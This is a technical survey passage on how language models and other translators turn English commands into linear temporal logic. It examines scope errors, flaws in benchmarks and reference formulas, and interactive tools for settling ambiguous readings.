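### Nesting of temporal operators

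A translator that builds a formula from the top of the tree downwards settles scope by the order in which it picks symbols. Schön and colleagues built one that works this way. For a command to "stay out of parking lot 2 until you reach house 4" whenever the robot is at street 5, it picks G, then →, then "street_5" and U, then ¬ and "house_4", and finally "parking_lot_2":

G(street_5 → ((¬parking_lot_2) U house_4))

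If the translator picked ¬ before U, the result would be G(street_5 → ¬(parking_lot_2 U house_4)), in which "not" takes wide scope. All the symbols would be right, but the robot could drive into the parking lot as long as it didn't stay there continuously until it reached the house. Schön and colleagues point out that a wrong choice at one level carries over to the levels below it.

They also tested several translators on 249 nested formulas, each with eight English wordings. Software checked for logical equivalence, so regrouping that kept the meaning counted as correct. Claude Opus 5.5 got 26% wrong and GPT-6 Astra 27%. These figures also include wrong operators and wrong propositions, so they are only an upper limit on nesting errors.

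Language models could produce some nested formulas correctly in 2023. The experts' sentence requires c infinitely often if every a is eventually followed by a b, and Codex correctly translated it as G(a → F b) → G F c. Bloom translated it correctly only when given Codex's translations of the parts.

Missing brackets are a known risk. Aruta and colleagues warn models about them in the prompt, giving ⟨⟨Machine⟩⟩ G(paid → ticket_printed) as correct and ⟨⟨Machine⟩⟩ (G paid → ticket_printed) as incorrect. The second formula requires the machine to print a ticket only if "paid" is true forever. Aruta and colleagues don't report how often models made the mistake despite the warning.

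Even human experts can miss a reversed "until". One sentence in the same study says that a request stays pending until someone supplies a missing detail. A fine-tuned model swapped the two sides of every "until" in the sentence, which gives formulas like supplied U pending instead of pending U supplied. The swapped formula is true whenever the request is pending at step 0. The trace "{pending}, then { } for ever" therefore satisfies it, although the request stops being pending and nobody ever supplies the detail. By the definition of U, all six automatic judges were right to reject the translation. The two human experts first disagreed and then accepted it as faithful.

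### Negation

None of these studies measures how often a model puts "not" at the wrong level of the formula. Aruta and colleagues say that added or missing negations, which are a different error, were rare after fine-tuning.

The scope of negation also matters in their logic. "The gateway cannot guarantee that the message arrives" should be translated as ¬⟨⟨Gateway⟩⟩ F arrive, which means that the gateway has no sure way of getting the message through. Moving "not" inside gives ⟨⟨Gateway⟩⟩ ¬F arrive, which means that the gateway can make sure the message never arrives. If the outcome depends on another agent, the first can be true and the second false. The prompt states which formula to use for inability, so the results are weak evidence of which one models would choose by themselves.

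A model can also learn a reading from the worked examples in its prompt. In a later prompt, Cosler and colleagues translate "a can only happen if b happened before" as ¬a U b. The negation has the right scope, but U is too strong because if neither a nor b ever happens, the rule is satisfied but the formula is false. The formula also allows a to happen at the same step as b, although the sentence says "before".

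The experts' reference formulas also have negation problems. Cosler and colleagues list five sentences that the tool couldn't translate even with human help, and for three of them the reference formula looks wrong.

- For "not a holds at most two timestamps", the reference is ¬G ¬(a ∧ X a). The two negations cancel, which leaves F(a ∧ X a). This requires a at two steps in a row at some point. The trace "{a}, {a}, then { } for ever" satisfies it, although a is false at every step from step 2 onwards.
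- A sentence that allows a two steps to recover after it fails has the same reference formula. G(a ∨ X a ∨ X X a), which forbids three steps in a row without a, would fit both sentences better.
- For "a releases b", the reference is (b U (b ∧ ¬a)) ∨ G b. The usual definition of release has a in place of ¬a. The trace "{b}, then { } for ever" satisfies the reference but not the definition, because b stops before a has happened.

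A correct translation of these sentences would therefore have differed from the printed formulas. Cosler and colleagues graded translations against the meaning the expert intended, so it is unclear whether the tool lost any points for such differences.

### Grouping of "and" and "or"

The best evidence on grouping concerns phrases that two halves of a sentence share. In a sentence such as "Bob can, but Albert cannot, keep the machine operative at all times", the last phrase applies to both men:

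⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩ G operative ∧ ¬⟨⟨Albert⟩⟩ G operative

When two agents share a goal, models sometimes fail to assign it to the second agent, according to Aruta and colleagues. Models also have trouble with "and the rover can too", where the listener has to infer what the rover can do. These errors resemble confusion over how much of a command "while avoiding A" applies to, although here each sentence has only one sensible reading. Aruta and colleagues list them among the main errors that remain after fine-tuning but don't give a count.

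A correct translation of a command with "or" does not always show that a model can resolve scope. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, all 30 translations were correct for a requirement to keep retrying a failed setup until one of several stopping conditions occurs. But U ("until") distributes over "or" on its right side, so retry U (b ∨ c) and (retry U b) ∨ (retry U c) are equivalent, and a model could use either grouping and be right.

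Grouping does matter in the override requirement, where "except during EMCON and HERO conditions" can forbid the override when either condition is active or only when both are. GPT-5 mini's formula treats either condition as enough for an exception, which is probably the intended reading. Newcomb and Ochoa discuss only the direction of the arrow for this requirement, so a model that picked the other grouping would have failed for two reasons.

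The later prompt by Cosler and colleagues, which explains "a and b never occur" incorrectly, also contains a grouping mistake that a model could copy. It gives the translation as G ¬a & b, without brackets. Under Jackson's order of precedence, this formula means that a never happens and that b is true at step 0.

### Every time or only once

Leaving out "always" (G) is the most common mistake people make when they write formulas, and models make it too. Newcomb and Ochoa found 18 cases of a missing temporal operator, but they don't say how many of these were missing G.

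The true number may be higher, because they appear to have accepted at least one formula without a G. To show how a visualisation tool works, they print GPT-5.2's translation of their first requirement:

(f ∨ ¬a) → X e

This formula checks its condition only at step 0. On the trace "{a}, {f}, then { } forever", f happens at step 1 and e never follows, yet the formula is true. With a G in front, it would be false. Newcomb and Ochoa describe the requirement as a simple implication, and such a software requirement normally applies at all times. The checkers still counted all 30 translations of it, including this one, as correct. If the requirement does apply at every step, they overlooked the same G that people overlook in the surveys.

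Translators also confuse a state with the event that starts it. "The temperature rises above 100 degrees" can mean that the temperature is above 100 at some point, or that it crosses from below 100 to above it. If the temperature starts at 120 and stays there, only the first meaning is true. The bell command raised the same problem when a single ring lasted several steps. Ye and colleagues tell their annotators to use the crossing meaning only if the requirement explicitly describes a change. They report that their fine-tuned model fails mainly on unclear events of this kind and on unusual ways of expressing propositions.

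### Why would a model prefer one reading?

One possible explanation is that the phrase that comes first gets the widest scope. This fits Codex's correct translation of the sentence about every a being followed by a b. The sentence starts with "if", and the formula's outermost operator is →. The explanation doesn't fit "One of the following aps will hold at all instances", which starts with the choice. Word order would favour (G a) ∨ (G b) ∨ (G c), but Codex gave the expert's meaning, G(a ∨ b ∨ c). A habit of putting G outermost would explain that answer, but not the one where → is outermost. Neither rule accounts for both answers, though two sentences can't rule out a tendency.

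Models may also copy the examples in their prompts. Both worked examples in nl2spec's original prompt leave out the brackets after G. One translates "Globally if a holds then c is true until b" as G a → c U b, which by Jackson's order applies only if a is always true. If Codex had also left out the brackets, it would have written G a → X X b for the sentence about the next two steps, but the formula that Cosler and colleagues print has G around the whole implication. Their tool's parser may have added some brackets, but a parser that followed Jackson's order would not have put them around the implication.

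A third possibility is that models tend to produce formula shapes that were common in training. Schön and colleagues tested models on 249 nested formulas whose shapes they had kept out of the training data. Their best fine-tuned language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 52% on these and 84% on mining-robot commands that combine patterns from a fixed catalogue. Claude Opus 5.5, which they didn't fine-tune, also fell, from 97% to 74%, so the nested formulas are evidently harder for other reasons too, and unfamiliar shapes can explain only part of Qwen's drop.

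Fine-tuning on ambiguous sentences doesn't guarantee that a model will give both readings. Aruta and colleagues split their data so that sentences with two readings were about equally common in the training and test sets, which means the four fine-tuned models trained on the same roughly 109 of them. Their scores on such sentences still ranged from 0.27 to 0.63. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, because Mistral-7B is more than twice as large as Qwen-3B and scored slightly lower.

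Inferring a model's preference from a single answer is also risky. When Newcomb and Ochoa compared repeated translations of the same requirement, two of GPT-5.2's formulas had the same structure only 37% of the time, compared with 67% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most consistent model. Some formulas with different structures were logically equivalent, so the meaning changed less often than these figures suggest.

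## What do benchmark scores show about scope?

Published accuracy scores for translators range from about 1% to 100%, and none measures scope separately. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuned translators got 95–100% of formulas right. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports 27.8% for its own system and less for every other system tested. Both studies count a formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula, and two systems appear in both.

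| System | *GinSign* | *NeuroNL2LTL* |
|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL, Liu and colleagues' translator for robot commands | 100% | 2.1% |
| NL2TL, which fine-tunes a T5 model | 95–99% | 6.8% |
| The study's own system | 100% | 27.8% |
| Prompted language models | 42–44% | 7–15% |

### Why the same translators score 100% and 2%

The main difference is the data. English and colleagues used VLTL-Bench, a set of short sentences built from templates, such as "prop_1 must keep holding until prop_2 holds infinitely often". The scores in the table don't depend on which action each placeholder stands for. When the translator also had to name the right actions and objects, Lang2LTL's score fell to between 39% and 74%, a loss unrelated to scope.

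Quansah and Bonnah used VERIFY, whose sentences average 55 words. Each sentence comes with a list that defines up to eight propositions, and the translator has to pick the right ones. Quansah and Bonnah note that Lang2LTL and NL2TL were built for simpler commands. They may not have run the same NL2TL as English and colleagues, because they describe it as prompting GPT-4, while English and colleagues describe a language model that picks out the propositions and a T5 model that translates the rest.

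Unfamiliar data and more deeply nested formulas only partly explain the low scores on VERIFY. A basic neural translator that Quansah and Bonnah trained on VERIFY itself scored only 11.2%. Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah (2026), who introduced the dataset in *VERIFY*, grouped formulas by the depth of their trees. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model got 15% right at depth 13 or more, but even at depths 1 to 4 it got only 35% right.

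The 42–44% for prompting comes from running NL2LTL, a tool whose user supplies formula templates and example translations, on GPT-4.1. That figure is a poor guide to prompting in general. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test on the same benchmark in which nl2spec's prompt got 88–92% right with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

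### What the datasets contain

| Dataset | Sentences | Distinct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| GLTL (robot navigation) | 11,109 | 37 |
| Cleanup World (robot commands) | 3,371 | 37 |
| ConformalNL2LTL (robot tasks) | 1,000 | 212 |
| Navi (commands in a grid world) | 7,474 | 6,414 |
| VLTL-Bench, each of three sets | about 7,300–7,500 | about 5,400–6,200, from 43 templates |
| VERIFY | over 200,000 | at least 16,821 |

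The number of distinct formulas in VERIFY is uncertain because Quansah and colleagues report about 15,900 overall but 16,821 for the aerospace sentences alone. VLTL-Bench and VERIFY both record one reference formula per sentence, as do the published samples from the older sets. So if a sentence has two readings, a translator that gives the unrecorded one gets no credit.

#### VLTL-Bench

English and colleagues added seven sentence-formula pairs of their own to the 36 that Cosler and colleagues collected from experts. A program picks one of the 43 pairs at random as a template and fills in actions and objects from a warehouse, a rescue mission or a set of traffic lights. GPT-4o then removes sentences that look nonsensical or incorrect.

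Each template therefore produces about 170 sentences per set. If the sentences were split at random into training and test data, the training data would include every template. A fine-tuned translator could then score 100% by memorizing which formula goes with which wording, without any general ability to work out scope.

The templates also appear to settle the same ambiguity differently. One template begins "If prop_1 holds and prop_2 holds next" and requires prop_3 one step later. Its formula, G((a ∧ X b) → X X c), applies at every step. One of the experts' sentences also starts with "if", but its formula, b → X((c U a) ∨ G c), applies only at step 0. If both reference formulas are in the benchmark, a translator that treats "if" consistently will get one of them wrong, while a translator trained on the benchmark can memorise which sentence needs a G.

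Some scope errors can't affect the score. The reference for "prop_1 must keep holding until prop_2 holds infinitely often" is p U (G F q), which is equivalent to G F q, so p has no effect, just as in p U (F q). A translation that omits p therefore gets full marks, and so does G F(p U q).

#### The older robot-command sets

GLTL has about 300 sentences for each formula and Cleanup World about 91, so they mostly test whether a translator recognises many wordings of a few commands. The sample from GLTL, "enter the blue or red room and proceed until the green room", becomes F((red ∨ blue) ∧ F green), and the phrase "the blue or red room" makes the grouping clear.

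Navi has far more formulas, but its sample sentence is also weak evidence about grouping. "At some time get hold apple or whenever acquire pear" becomes F(apple ∨ F pear), which is equivalent to (F apple) ∨ (F pear) because F distributes over "or". Apart from grouping, the translation treats "whenever" as "at some point" rather than "every time".

#### VERIFY

VERIFY works in the opposite direction, from formulas to English. A program generates formulas at random, and a tool named Spot checks them. A second program turns each formula into stiff English called Intermediate Technical Language (ITL), which uses phrases such as "always" and "weakly until". The language model DeepSeek-R1 then invents meanings for the propositions and writes the final sentence.

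The results can be very hard to interpret. One of the paper's five samples uses round brackets in the English sentence to group its parts. Another, about a smart home, begins "If user presence persists until security arming triggers lights". With u for "the user is present", r for "security is armed" and q for "the lights are on", the matching part of the formula is (G u) W (r → q), but the English fits u W (r → q) better. The trace "{u, r}, then { } for ever" satisfies only the second, because the user leaves after step 0. A translator that gave the more natural scope would be marked wrong.

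Later in the same sentence, the lights stay on "until disarm occurs". This "until" stands for U, although the first stood for W. Nothing in the English indicates that the operators should differ.

Quansah and colleagues reviewed 10,000 entries themselves and found errors in fewer than 1%. They also had Llama 3.3 judge 18% of the dataset, and it accepted over 97% of those entries. Both checks tested whether a given formula matched its sentence. This is easier than recovering the formula from the sentence alone, and it doesn't reveal whether the sentence has a second reading.

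### What each measure detects

Exact match requires the same symbols in the same order as the reference formula, so it rejects correct formulas that are written differently. The best fine-tuned model in the VERIFY paper scored 5.4% on exact match and 31.5% on logical equivalence. About five in six of its correct formulas therefore differed in form from the reference.

Checking for logical equivalence ignores such differences, but it still assumes the reference formula is the right reading of the command. Two weaker checks don't need a reference. They test whether a formula is satisfiable (at least one trace makes it true) and non-trivial (at least one trace makes it false), which catches contradictions and formulas that are always true.

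Suppose a dataset contains "Do not keep the heater on until the guests arrive" and records the narrow reading, (¬heater) U guests, as its reference. The table compares that reference with the wide reading and with a translation that mistakenly drops "not".

| Check | (¬heater) U guests | ¬(heater U guests) | heater U guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well formed | pass | pass | pass |
| Satisfiable | pass | pass | pass |
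| Non-trivial | pass | pass | pass |
| Equivalent to the reference | pass | fail | fail |

Only the comparison with the reference distinguishes the two readings. Here it counts the wide-scope reading as wrong, although that is the more natural reading of this sentence, and gives it the same score as the mistake that reverses the command. The other checks cannot distinguish a formula from its negation, because whenever a formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, its negation is too.

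VLTL-Bench also checks a formula against two traces, one that should satisfy it and one that should violate it. This would catch the missing "not" in the heater example. But if the good trace is "{ }, {guests}, then { } for ever" and the bad one is "{heater}, {guests}, then { } for ever", both readings pass. The check can detect a scope error only if one of its traces is a separating trace.

### The gap between 86.2% and 27.8%

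In Quansah and Bonnah's test, 86.2% of their system's outputs were well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. So 58% of outputs passed these checks but differed in meaning from the reference. Their breakdown of errors implies a lower pass rate, about 79%, which would reduce the 58% to 52%.

Part of the system's training rewards formulas for passing these checks. This reward raised equivalence from 18.2% to 27.8%, but it can't train the system to choose between two sound readings. The repair step has a similar weakness. When an output can't be parsed, the system tries edits such as adding or removing a bracket and accepts the first one that works, so the edit can decide the scope without reference to the English. Repaired outputs were equivalent to the reference 18.4% of the time, compared with 29.1% for the rest, although Quansah and Bonnah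 attribute the difference to harder sentences.

They examined 100 formulas from the gap and classed 41 as having incorrect scope. If that share is typical, scope errors affect 21–24% of all outputs, though the margin of error is wide because the sample is small. One example is (p U q) → r in place of p U (q → r). The mistaken formula is stricter here. For instance, the trace "{p}, {q}, then { } for ever" satisfies only the correct formula.

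This is the most direct count of scope errors so far, but it may include legitimate readings, because the category covers any misplaced operator, whether or not the English allows the other nesting.

In the VERIFY paper, Quansah and colleagues sorted 100 errors made by a different model, Llama 3, into similar categories and reported the same five percentages (41, 28, 17, 9 and 5) as the later analysis. Their sample included formulas that couldn't be parsed, while the later one contained only formulas that had passed every check. Identical results from such different samples are very unlikely, so the two analyses should not count as independent evidence.

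Some of the scope errors may also come from ITL. Under the published rules, G(p ∧ q) and (G p) ∧ q both become "always, p and q", even though they differ in meaning: the trace "{p, q}, then {p} forever" satisfies only the second. Quansah and Bonnah say that all 15 million formulas they tested survived conversion to ITL and back, so their software must use brackets or some other rule that the definition leaves out. One ITL example in the VERIFY paper has brackets, but the five dataset samples printed there have none. If the models saw text like those samples, the missing brackets would help explain why none converted more than 56.4% of ITL sentences back into an equivalent formula, a task that should be mechanical.

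### Errors in the reference material

Mistakes in reference formulas and worked examples can also distort scores. As noted earlier, the two formulas in nl2spec's original prompt, G a → c U b and G r → F g, lack brackets after G in the printed paper. A later prompt repeats the mistake with G a → F e. (The versions in the tool's public repository may differ.)

The explanation in the original prompt translates "if a holds then c is true until b" as one unit, a → c U b, and then puts G in front without adding brackets, so the intended formula is G(a → (c U b)).

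A translator that copies this style may interpret the scope correctly but still write the wrong formula. A scorer that follows the precedence rules will count that as a scope error, while one that infers the missing brackets may accept a formula from a translator that got the scope wrong.

The printed reference for "not a holds at most two timestamps" doesn't match its sentence either. As the previous section showed, it requires a at two steps in a row. The sentence could instead mean that a is never false for more than two steps in a row, or that it is false at no more than two steps in total:

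- In a row: G(a ∨ X a ∨ X X a)
- In total: G(¬a → X G(¬a → X G a))

The trace "{ }, {a}, { }, {a}, { }, then {a} forever" satisfies the first formula but violates the second. Neither formula is equivalent to the reference, so a translator that produced either one would fail an automatic comparison, even though both are sensible readings.

VLTL-Bench reuses the experts' 36 pairs. If English and colleagues kept the three references that look wrong, about 7% of the benchmark's answers are faulty. A translator that translated every sentence correctly could then score no more than about 93%, and a fine-tuned translator could reach 100% only by learning to reproduce the faulty answers.

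### A test that would measure scope

A better test would start with groups of related sentences. Each group would have one ambiguous command and a clear version of each reading:

- Ambiguous: "The red lamp or the green lamp must always be on."
- Clear: "At all times, the red lamp or the green lamp must be on." This is G(red ∨ green).
- Clear: "Either the red lamp must always be on or the green lamp must." This is (G red) ∨ (G green).

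The clear versions show whether a translator can produce each formula when the English requires it. If it can, its answer to the ambiguous sentence shows a preference. If it writes G(red ∨ green) for all three sentences, it has made a scope error on the last one. The test should supply the atomic propositions so that naming mistakes don't affect the result.

Before the test, at least two experts should independently list every reading of each ambiguous sentence. Software can then merge equivalent formulas and find traces that distinguish the rest. Some groups should contain equivalent regroupings, such as F(a ∨ b) and (F a) ∨ (F b), to check that the scoring doesn't penalise them.

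The test also needs a record of how people interpret each command. Asking them to write formulas would work badly, since people often leave out G. It would be better to describe a separating trace in plain English and ask whether the instruction was followed. For example, the description could say that the two lamps take turns and one is always lit. If 80 of 100 people say yes, most accept the reading that lets the lamps alternate.

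Each of the translator's answers would then count as the reading most people chose, another listed reading, or a formula that matches none of them. A second round should ask the translator for all the readings and count how many of the listed ones it gives and how many of its formulas match none. The results should appear separately for each kind of ambiguity, because a translator could give "or" the right scope and still misplace "not".

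For a margin of error of about ten percentage points, each kind of ambiguity needs roughly 100 groups. The groups must use different sentence patterns, not one pattern with the objects changed, and fine-tuned translators must not have trained on them. VLTL-Bench could supply some of the material, since it already pairs templates with traces. Each template would need a list of readings instead of a single reference, and traces that distinguish those readings instead of the current pairs.

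## How can the intended reading be identified before the formula is used?

Like the command about the kitchen and the hall, "eventually visit A and B" has three readings: F(A ∧ B) for being in both regions at once, (F A) ∧ (F B) for separate visits, and F(A ∧ F B) for visiting A first. Someone has to choose one before a planner uses the formula, and the methods for choosing differ mainly in what that person has to do.

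| Method | What the user does | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Partial translation | Corrects the formula for a phrase | LTL |
| Examples | Shows one behaviour, then accepts or rejects others | Which behaviour they want |
| Fixed wording | Rewrites the command in restricted English | What each permitted phrase means |
| Confidence | Chooses the next symbol when the models are unsure | LTL |

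### Correcting the formula for a phrase

The nl2spec tool by Cosler and colleagues displays its formula next to a list of phrases from the command, each paired with a piece of the formula. For the command about two grants, one pair matches "do not hold at the same time" with ¬(g0 ∧ g1). The user can edit, add or delete pairs. The tool then puts the new list into its prompt, and the language model rewrites the whole formula. This repeats until the user approves.

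The first attempt was right for 16 of the 36 expert sentences. Editing fixed another 15 within three rounds (1.86 on average), for a total of 31, or 86%. Those 15 probably include the needless repair to "a holds until b holds or always a holds". Cosler and colleagues translated the remaining five sentences by hand.

The 86% figure depends on the user knowing LTL. Cosler and colleagues appear to have made the edits themselves, using the experts' formulas as targets. One edit replaced the formula for "b must hold in the next two steps" with b ∨ X b. A user who can write that formula has already worked out the hard part of the sentence.

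Editing phrases is also an awkward way to settle scope. In "eventually visit A and B", the obvious pairs are "eventually" with F, "visit A" with A, and "B" with B, but these are the same under every reading because the readings differ only in how the pieces combine. Pairing "visit A and B" with A ∧ B suggests F(A ∧ B). For separate visits, the user has to enter (F A) ∧ (F B) as the translation of the entire command, which amounts to writing the formula by hand.

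#### SynthTL's trees

*Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) describes SynthTL, a tool that records how the phrases in a command fit together. A language model picks out phrases, replaces each with a placeholder such as p, and translates what is left. It then repeats this for each phrase. A program builds the final formula by substitution, so no brackets can be omitted.

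```
"eventually visit A and B"      "eventually visit A and B"
          F p                        (F p) ∧ (F q)
           |                          /         \
  p = "visit A and B"         p = "visit A"    q = "B"
         A ∧ B                      A             B
```

The user checks each split and each small formula. Here the choice of reading is at the top of the tree, between F p and (F p) ∧ (F q). The user still has to read LTL, but only a few symbols at a time.

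Mendoza and colleagues tested SynthTL on the AMBA AHB bus, Arm's protocol for moving data between parts of a chip. The English descriptions of its three modules have 268, 436 and 643 words, and the handwritten formulas have 351 to 490 symbols. SynthTL reached a correct formula for every module with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each of these six runs, a person inspected 81 to 117 items, rewrote 16 to 26 small formulas and corrected up to 12 splits.

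For comparison, Mendoza and colleagues gave nl2spec correct translations of the phrases at the bottom of the tree. The language model combined them incorrectly in all six runs, even when it was given larger and larger pieces. Correct pieces therefore don't guarantee correct scope, although the failure may be rarer on short commands like the sentences in nl2spec's own test, which average 10 words.

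The pieces the language models produced could combine into between 83,000 and 9 × 10¹⁷ formulas. Mendoza and colleagues take this as a sign that the descriptions are highly ambiguous, but the count includes wrong translations and grows exponentially with the number of phrases. Three options for each of 38 phrases would give more than 10¹⁸ combinations.

#### What the model checker adds

SynthTL lets users keep every formula they find acceptable for a phrase. It then runs a model checker, a program that tests whether a system satisfies a formula, to find the combinations that hold for the hardware design. If several hold, it returns the strictest by default.

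Suppose an engineer accepts all three readings of "eventually visit A and B", and the robot's existing controller goes to A and then to B. The controller violates F(A ∧ B) but satisfies the other two readings. SynthTL would return the stricter of those, F(A ∧ F B), even if the controller goes to A first only because A is closer. If the engineer meant that the robot should be in both regions at once, the controller is faulty, and SynthTL would hide the fault by returning a formula that the controller satisfies.

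So the model checker helps only when people already trust the design, and a new command has no design to check against. In the bus study, the handwritten formulas served as the design, so the design was correct by construction.

When no combination holds, SynthTL marks the phrases that may have caused the failure. Mendoza and colleagues tested this by inserting a stray G, X or ¬ into correct trees. The marked phrases always included the altered one, but they made up 57% of the tree on average. A stricter filter reduced this to 39% but missed the altered phrase in 3% of cases. The test used only insertions that made the formula fail on the design. A misplaced operator that weakens the formula can go unnoticed, because a correct design satisfies the weaker formula too.

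### Judging examples

In *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020) ask users about behaviour instead of formulas. In their tool, LtlTalk, the user types a command and demonstrates it by steering a simulated robot around a grid. LtlTalk assumes that the user stops as soon as the task is done, so every shorter version of the demonstration counts as a failure. It also assumes that the user picks up nothing unnecessary.

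A solver then looks for formulas that fit the demonstration and the failures, preferring short formulas and those whose operators and propositions match words in the command. LtlTalk takes the two best candidates, searches for a trace that satisfies only one of them, and shows it as an animation. The user accepts or rejects the trace, and the process repeats until one candidate is left.

LtlTalk had four candidate formulas for the command "take one red item from 7,4". One required the robot to take every red item there, and another allowed it to take an item of any colour. The user rejected an animation in which the robot took a green item, then accepted one in which it took one of two red items and stayed on dry ground. Those two answers left only the intended formula.

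With "eventually visit A and B", the demonstration can settle part of the question. If the user drives to A and then to B, and the regions don't overlap, F(A ∧ B) is false of the demonstration and drops out. Three simple candidates remain:

| Behaviour | F B | F(A ∧ F B) | (F A) ∧ (F B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B (the demonstration) | true | true | true |
| B, then A | true | false | true |
| B only | true | false | false |

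A user who wants both visits in either order accepts "B, then A" and rejects "B only". If the regions overlap and the user wants the robot in both at once, the demonstration ends in the overlap and also fits (F A) ∧ (F B). To rule out that formula, LtlTalk needs to show separate visits, which the user rejects.

Gavran and colleagues tested LtlTalk on ten tasks and report that most needed one demonstration, fewer than four questions and less than 20 seconds. Each task came with a target formula, so the results are good evidence that the search works, but they don't show how reliably people judge the animations. Mendoza and colleagues object that traces of a complex formula are hard to analyse. LtlTalk reduces this difficulty by looking for short traces in simple worlds.

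The intended formula must also be among the candidates, because the user's answers cannot recover it if the limits on length or on the number of candidates exclude it. LtlTalk measures length by counting the different parts of a formula, so "A before B" has length 3 and (F A) ∧ (F B) has length 5. The preference for short formulas therefore favours a fixed order, while the word "and" in the command favours the longer formula.

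LtlTalk handles only tasks that the robot can finish, and it forbids most nesting of temporal operators. These limits exclude G(bell → F kitchen), so LtlTalk cannot offer a choice between the "every time" and "once" readings. They also exclude G F light and F G light. No finite animation can distinguish these two formulas, so a tool would have to include text saying that the light "keeps blinking for ever".

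A wrong choice can spread to later commands. Once LtlTalk has learned "take one red item from 7,4", it derives a rule that covers other colours, numbers and places. However, it offers a ranked list of possible behaviours for each new command, and a user can push a bad rule down the list by repeatedly choosing a different behaviour.

Some methods combine examples with a partial formula. Lutz, Neider and Roy (2022), in *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic*, let an engineer leave gaps in a formula, which an algorithm fills to fit examples of allowed and forbidden behaviour. The partial formula may not determine the operator scope. F(?) can be completed as F(A ∧ B), but also as F((F A) ∧ (F B)), which is equivalent to (F A) ∧ (F B). To distinguish these readings, the examples still have to include one in which the robot visits the regions separately.

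*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2025) learns finite-state machines from demonstrations and a description. A language model answers questions about which behaviours are acceptable, which saves the user work, but if the description is ambiguous, the model's answers determine the reading.

### Rewriting the command in fixed wording

A tool can instead accept only sentences that follow a fixed grammar, which assigns each sentence one formula. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, gives the example of LTLMoP, which takes robot goals in structured English. Mendoza and colleagues point out that the formula is then correct whenever the English is, but that writing such English can be a burden. The user must also interpret each sentence as the grammar defines it.

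In the catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues, the pattern F P means that P must happen at some point. Replacing P with "A and B" gives F(A ∧ B), which requires both at once. If they may happen at different times, the user needs two copies of the pattern. In FRET, NASA's tool for writing requirements, "The robot shall eventually satisfy A & B" also means both at once. In the catalogue of robot missions by Menghi and colleagues, however, the pattern for visiting a set of places gives (F A) ∧ (F B), and another pattern adds an order. Each rule is clear, but a user who moves from one system to another can get a different formula for nearly the same words.

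PROPEL, which Smith, Avrunin and colleagues introduced in 2002, makes more of the choices visible. A later version takes the user through a tree of questions about which events matter and how they relate. PROPEL produces finite-state machines, but some of its choices are easy to write in LTL. For "When the bell rings, go to the kitchen", they include:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the command apply to every ring? | G(bell → F kitchen) | (¬bell) W (bell ∧ F kitchen) |
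| Must the bell ring at some point? | add F bell | add nothing |
| May the robot visit the kitchen before the first ring? | add nothing | add (¬kitchen) W bell |

Users can still misread such questions. For example, a user expecting a guest may answer that the bell must ring, meaning only that it will. The formula F bell then makes the bell's ringing part of the robot's task.

FRET has fixed rules for some of these choices. A condition that starts with "when" applies each time it becomes true, so a user who means only the first ring has to say so in another way. If the user leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually". "The robot shall satisfy light_on" therefore requires the light to be on at some point, although many readers would think it must always be on.

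### Asking only when the models are unsure

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, try to involve the user as little as possible. Their tool builds a formula one symbol at a time:

1. It asks GPT-4o ten times for the next symbol, discards invalid answers, and treats each symbol's share of the rest as the model's confidence in it.
2. It lists every symbol whose share reaches a threshold. If there is only one, that symbol goes into the formula.
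3. If there are several, it makes a second list with DeepSeek v3 and keeps the symbols that are on both.
4. If more than one is left, the user chooses. If none is left, the translation fails.

The tool uses conformal prediction to set the threshold from 200 calibration commands with known formulas. For each command, it finds the lowest share that either model gave to a correct symbol at any step. For a target of 95%, it sets the threshold so that about 95% of these lowest shares are at or above it.

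Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the tool on deliveries, then tested it on more delivery tasks and on unfamiliar tasks such as sending messages and answering questions.

| Target | Correct on delivery tasks | Delivery commands that needed the user | Correct on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% |

The second model accounts for much of the reduction in user input. Without it, the user had to help with 30% to 36.5% of the delivery commands. When the tool always used GPT-4o's most frequent symbol, 87.4% of its formulas were correct.

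The guarantee assumes that the user picks the right symbol whenever it is on the list. It is an average over commands from the same source as the calibration set, so it may not hold for a particular kind of command. If 3% of commands had the same ambiguity as "visit A and B", the tool could get all of them wrong and still reach 95% overall.

"Correct" also means correct by the reading that Sundarsingh and colleagues chose. One of their commands tells a robot to avoid region 5 "until you reach street 4 while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. If "delivery" means that the delivery starts at this step and finishes later, the two readings are:

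- ((¬region5) U street4) ∧ F delivery
- (¬region5) U (street4 ∧ F delivery)

A robot that finishes the delivery and then goes to street 4, without entering region 5, satisfies only the first formula. Sundarsingh and colleagues counted the first as correct and the second as an error. They acknowledge that another user may mean the second, in which case the guarantee may fail.

Most users would find the questions hard to answer. A formula for visiting both regions at once can start F ( A ∧, and one for visiting them separately can start F ( A ). These first differ at the fourth symbol, so the tool would ask the user to choose between "∧" and a closing bracket. The models also made most of their mistakes with brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote F(monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument, which requires the robot to be at the monument from step 0. The correct formula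 was F(monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument).

Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest prefix notation as a remedy. It would also improve clarifying questions, because the two readings, F ∧ A B and ∧ F A F B, differ at the first symbol. A tool could explain the choice in words, as being in both regions at once or visiting each at some point.

### Does agreement mean that the command is clear?

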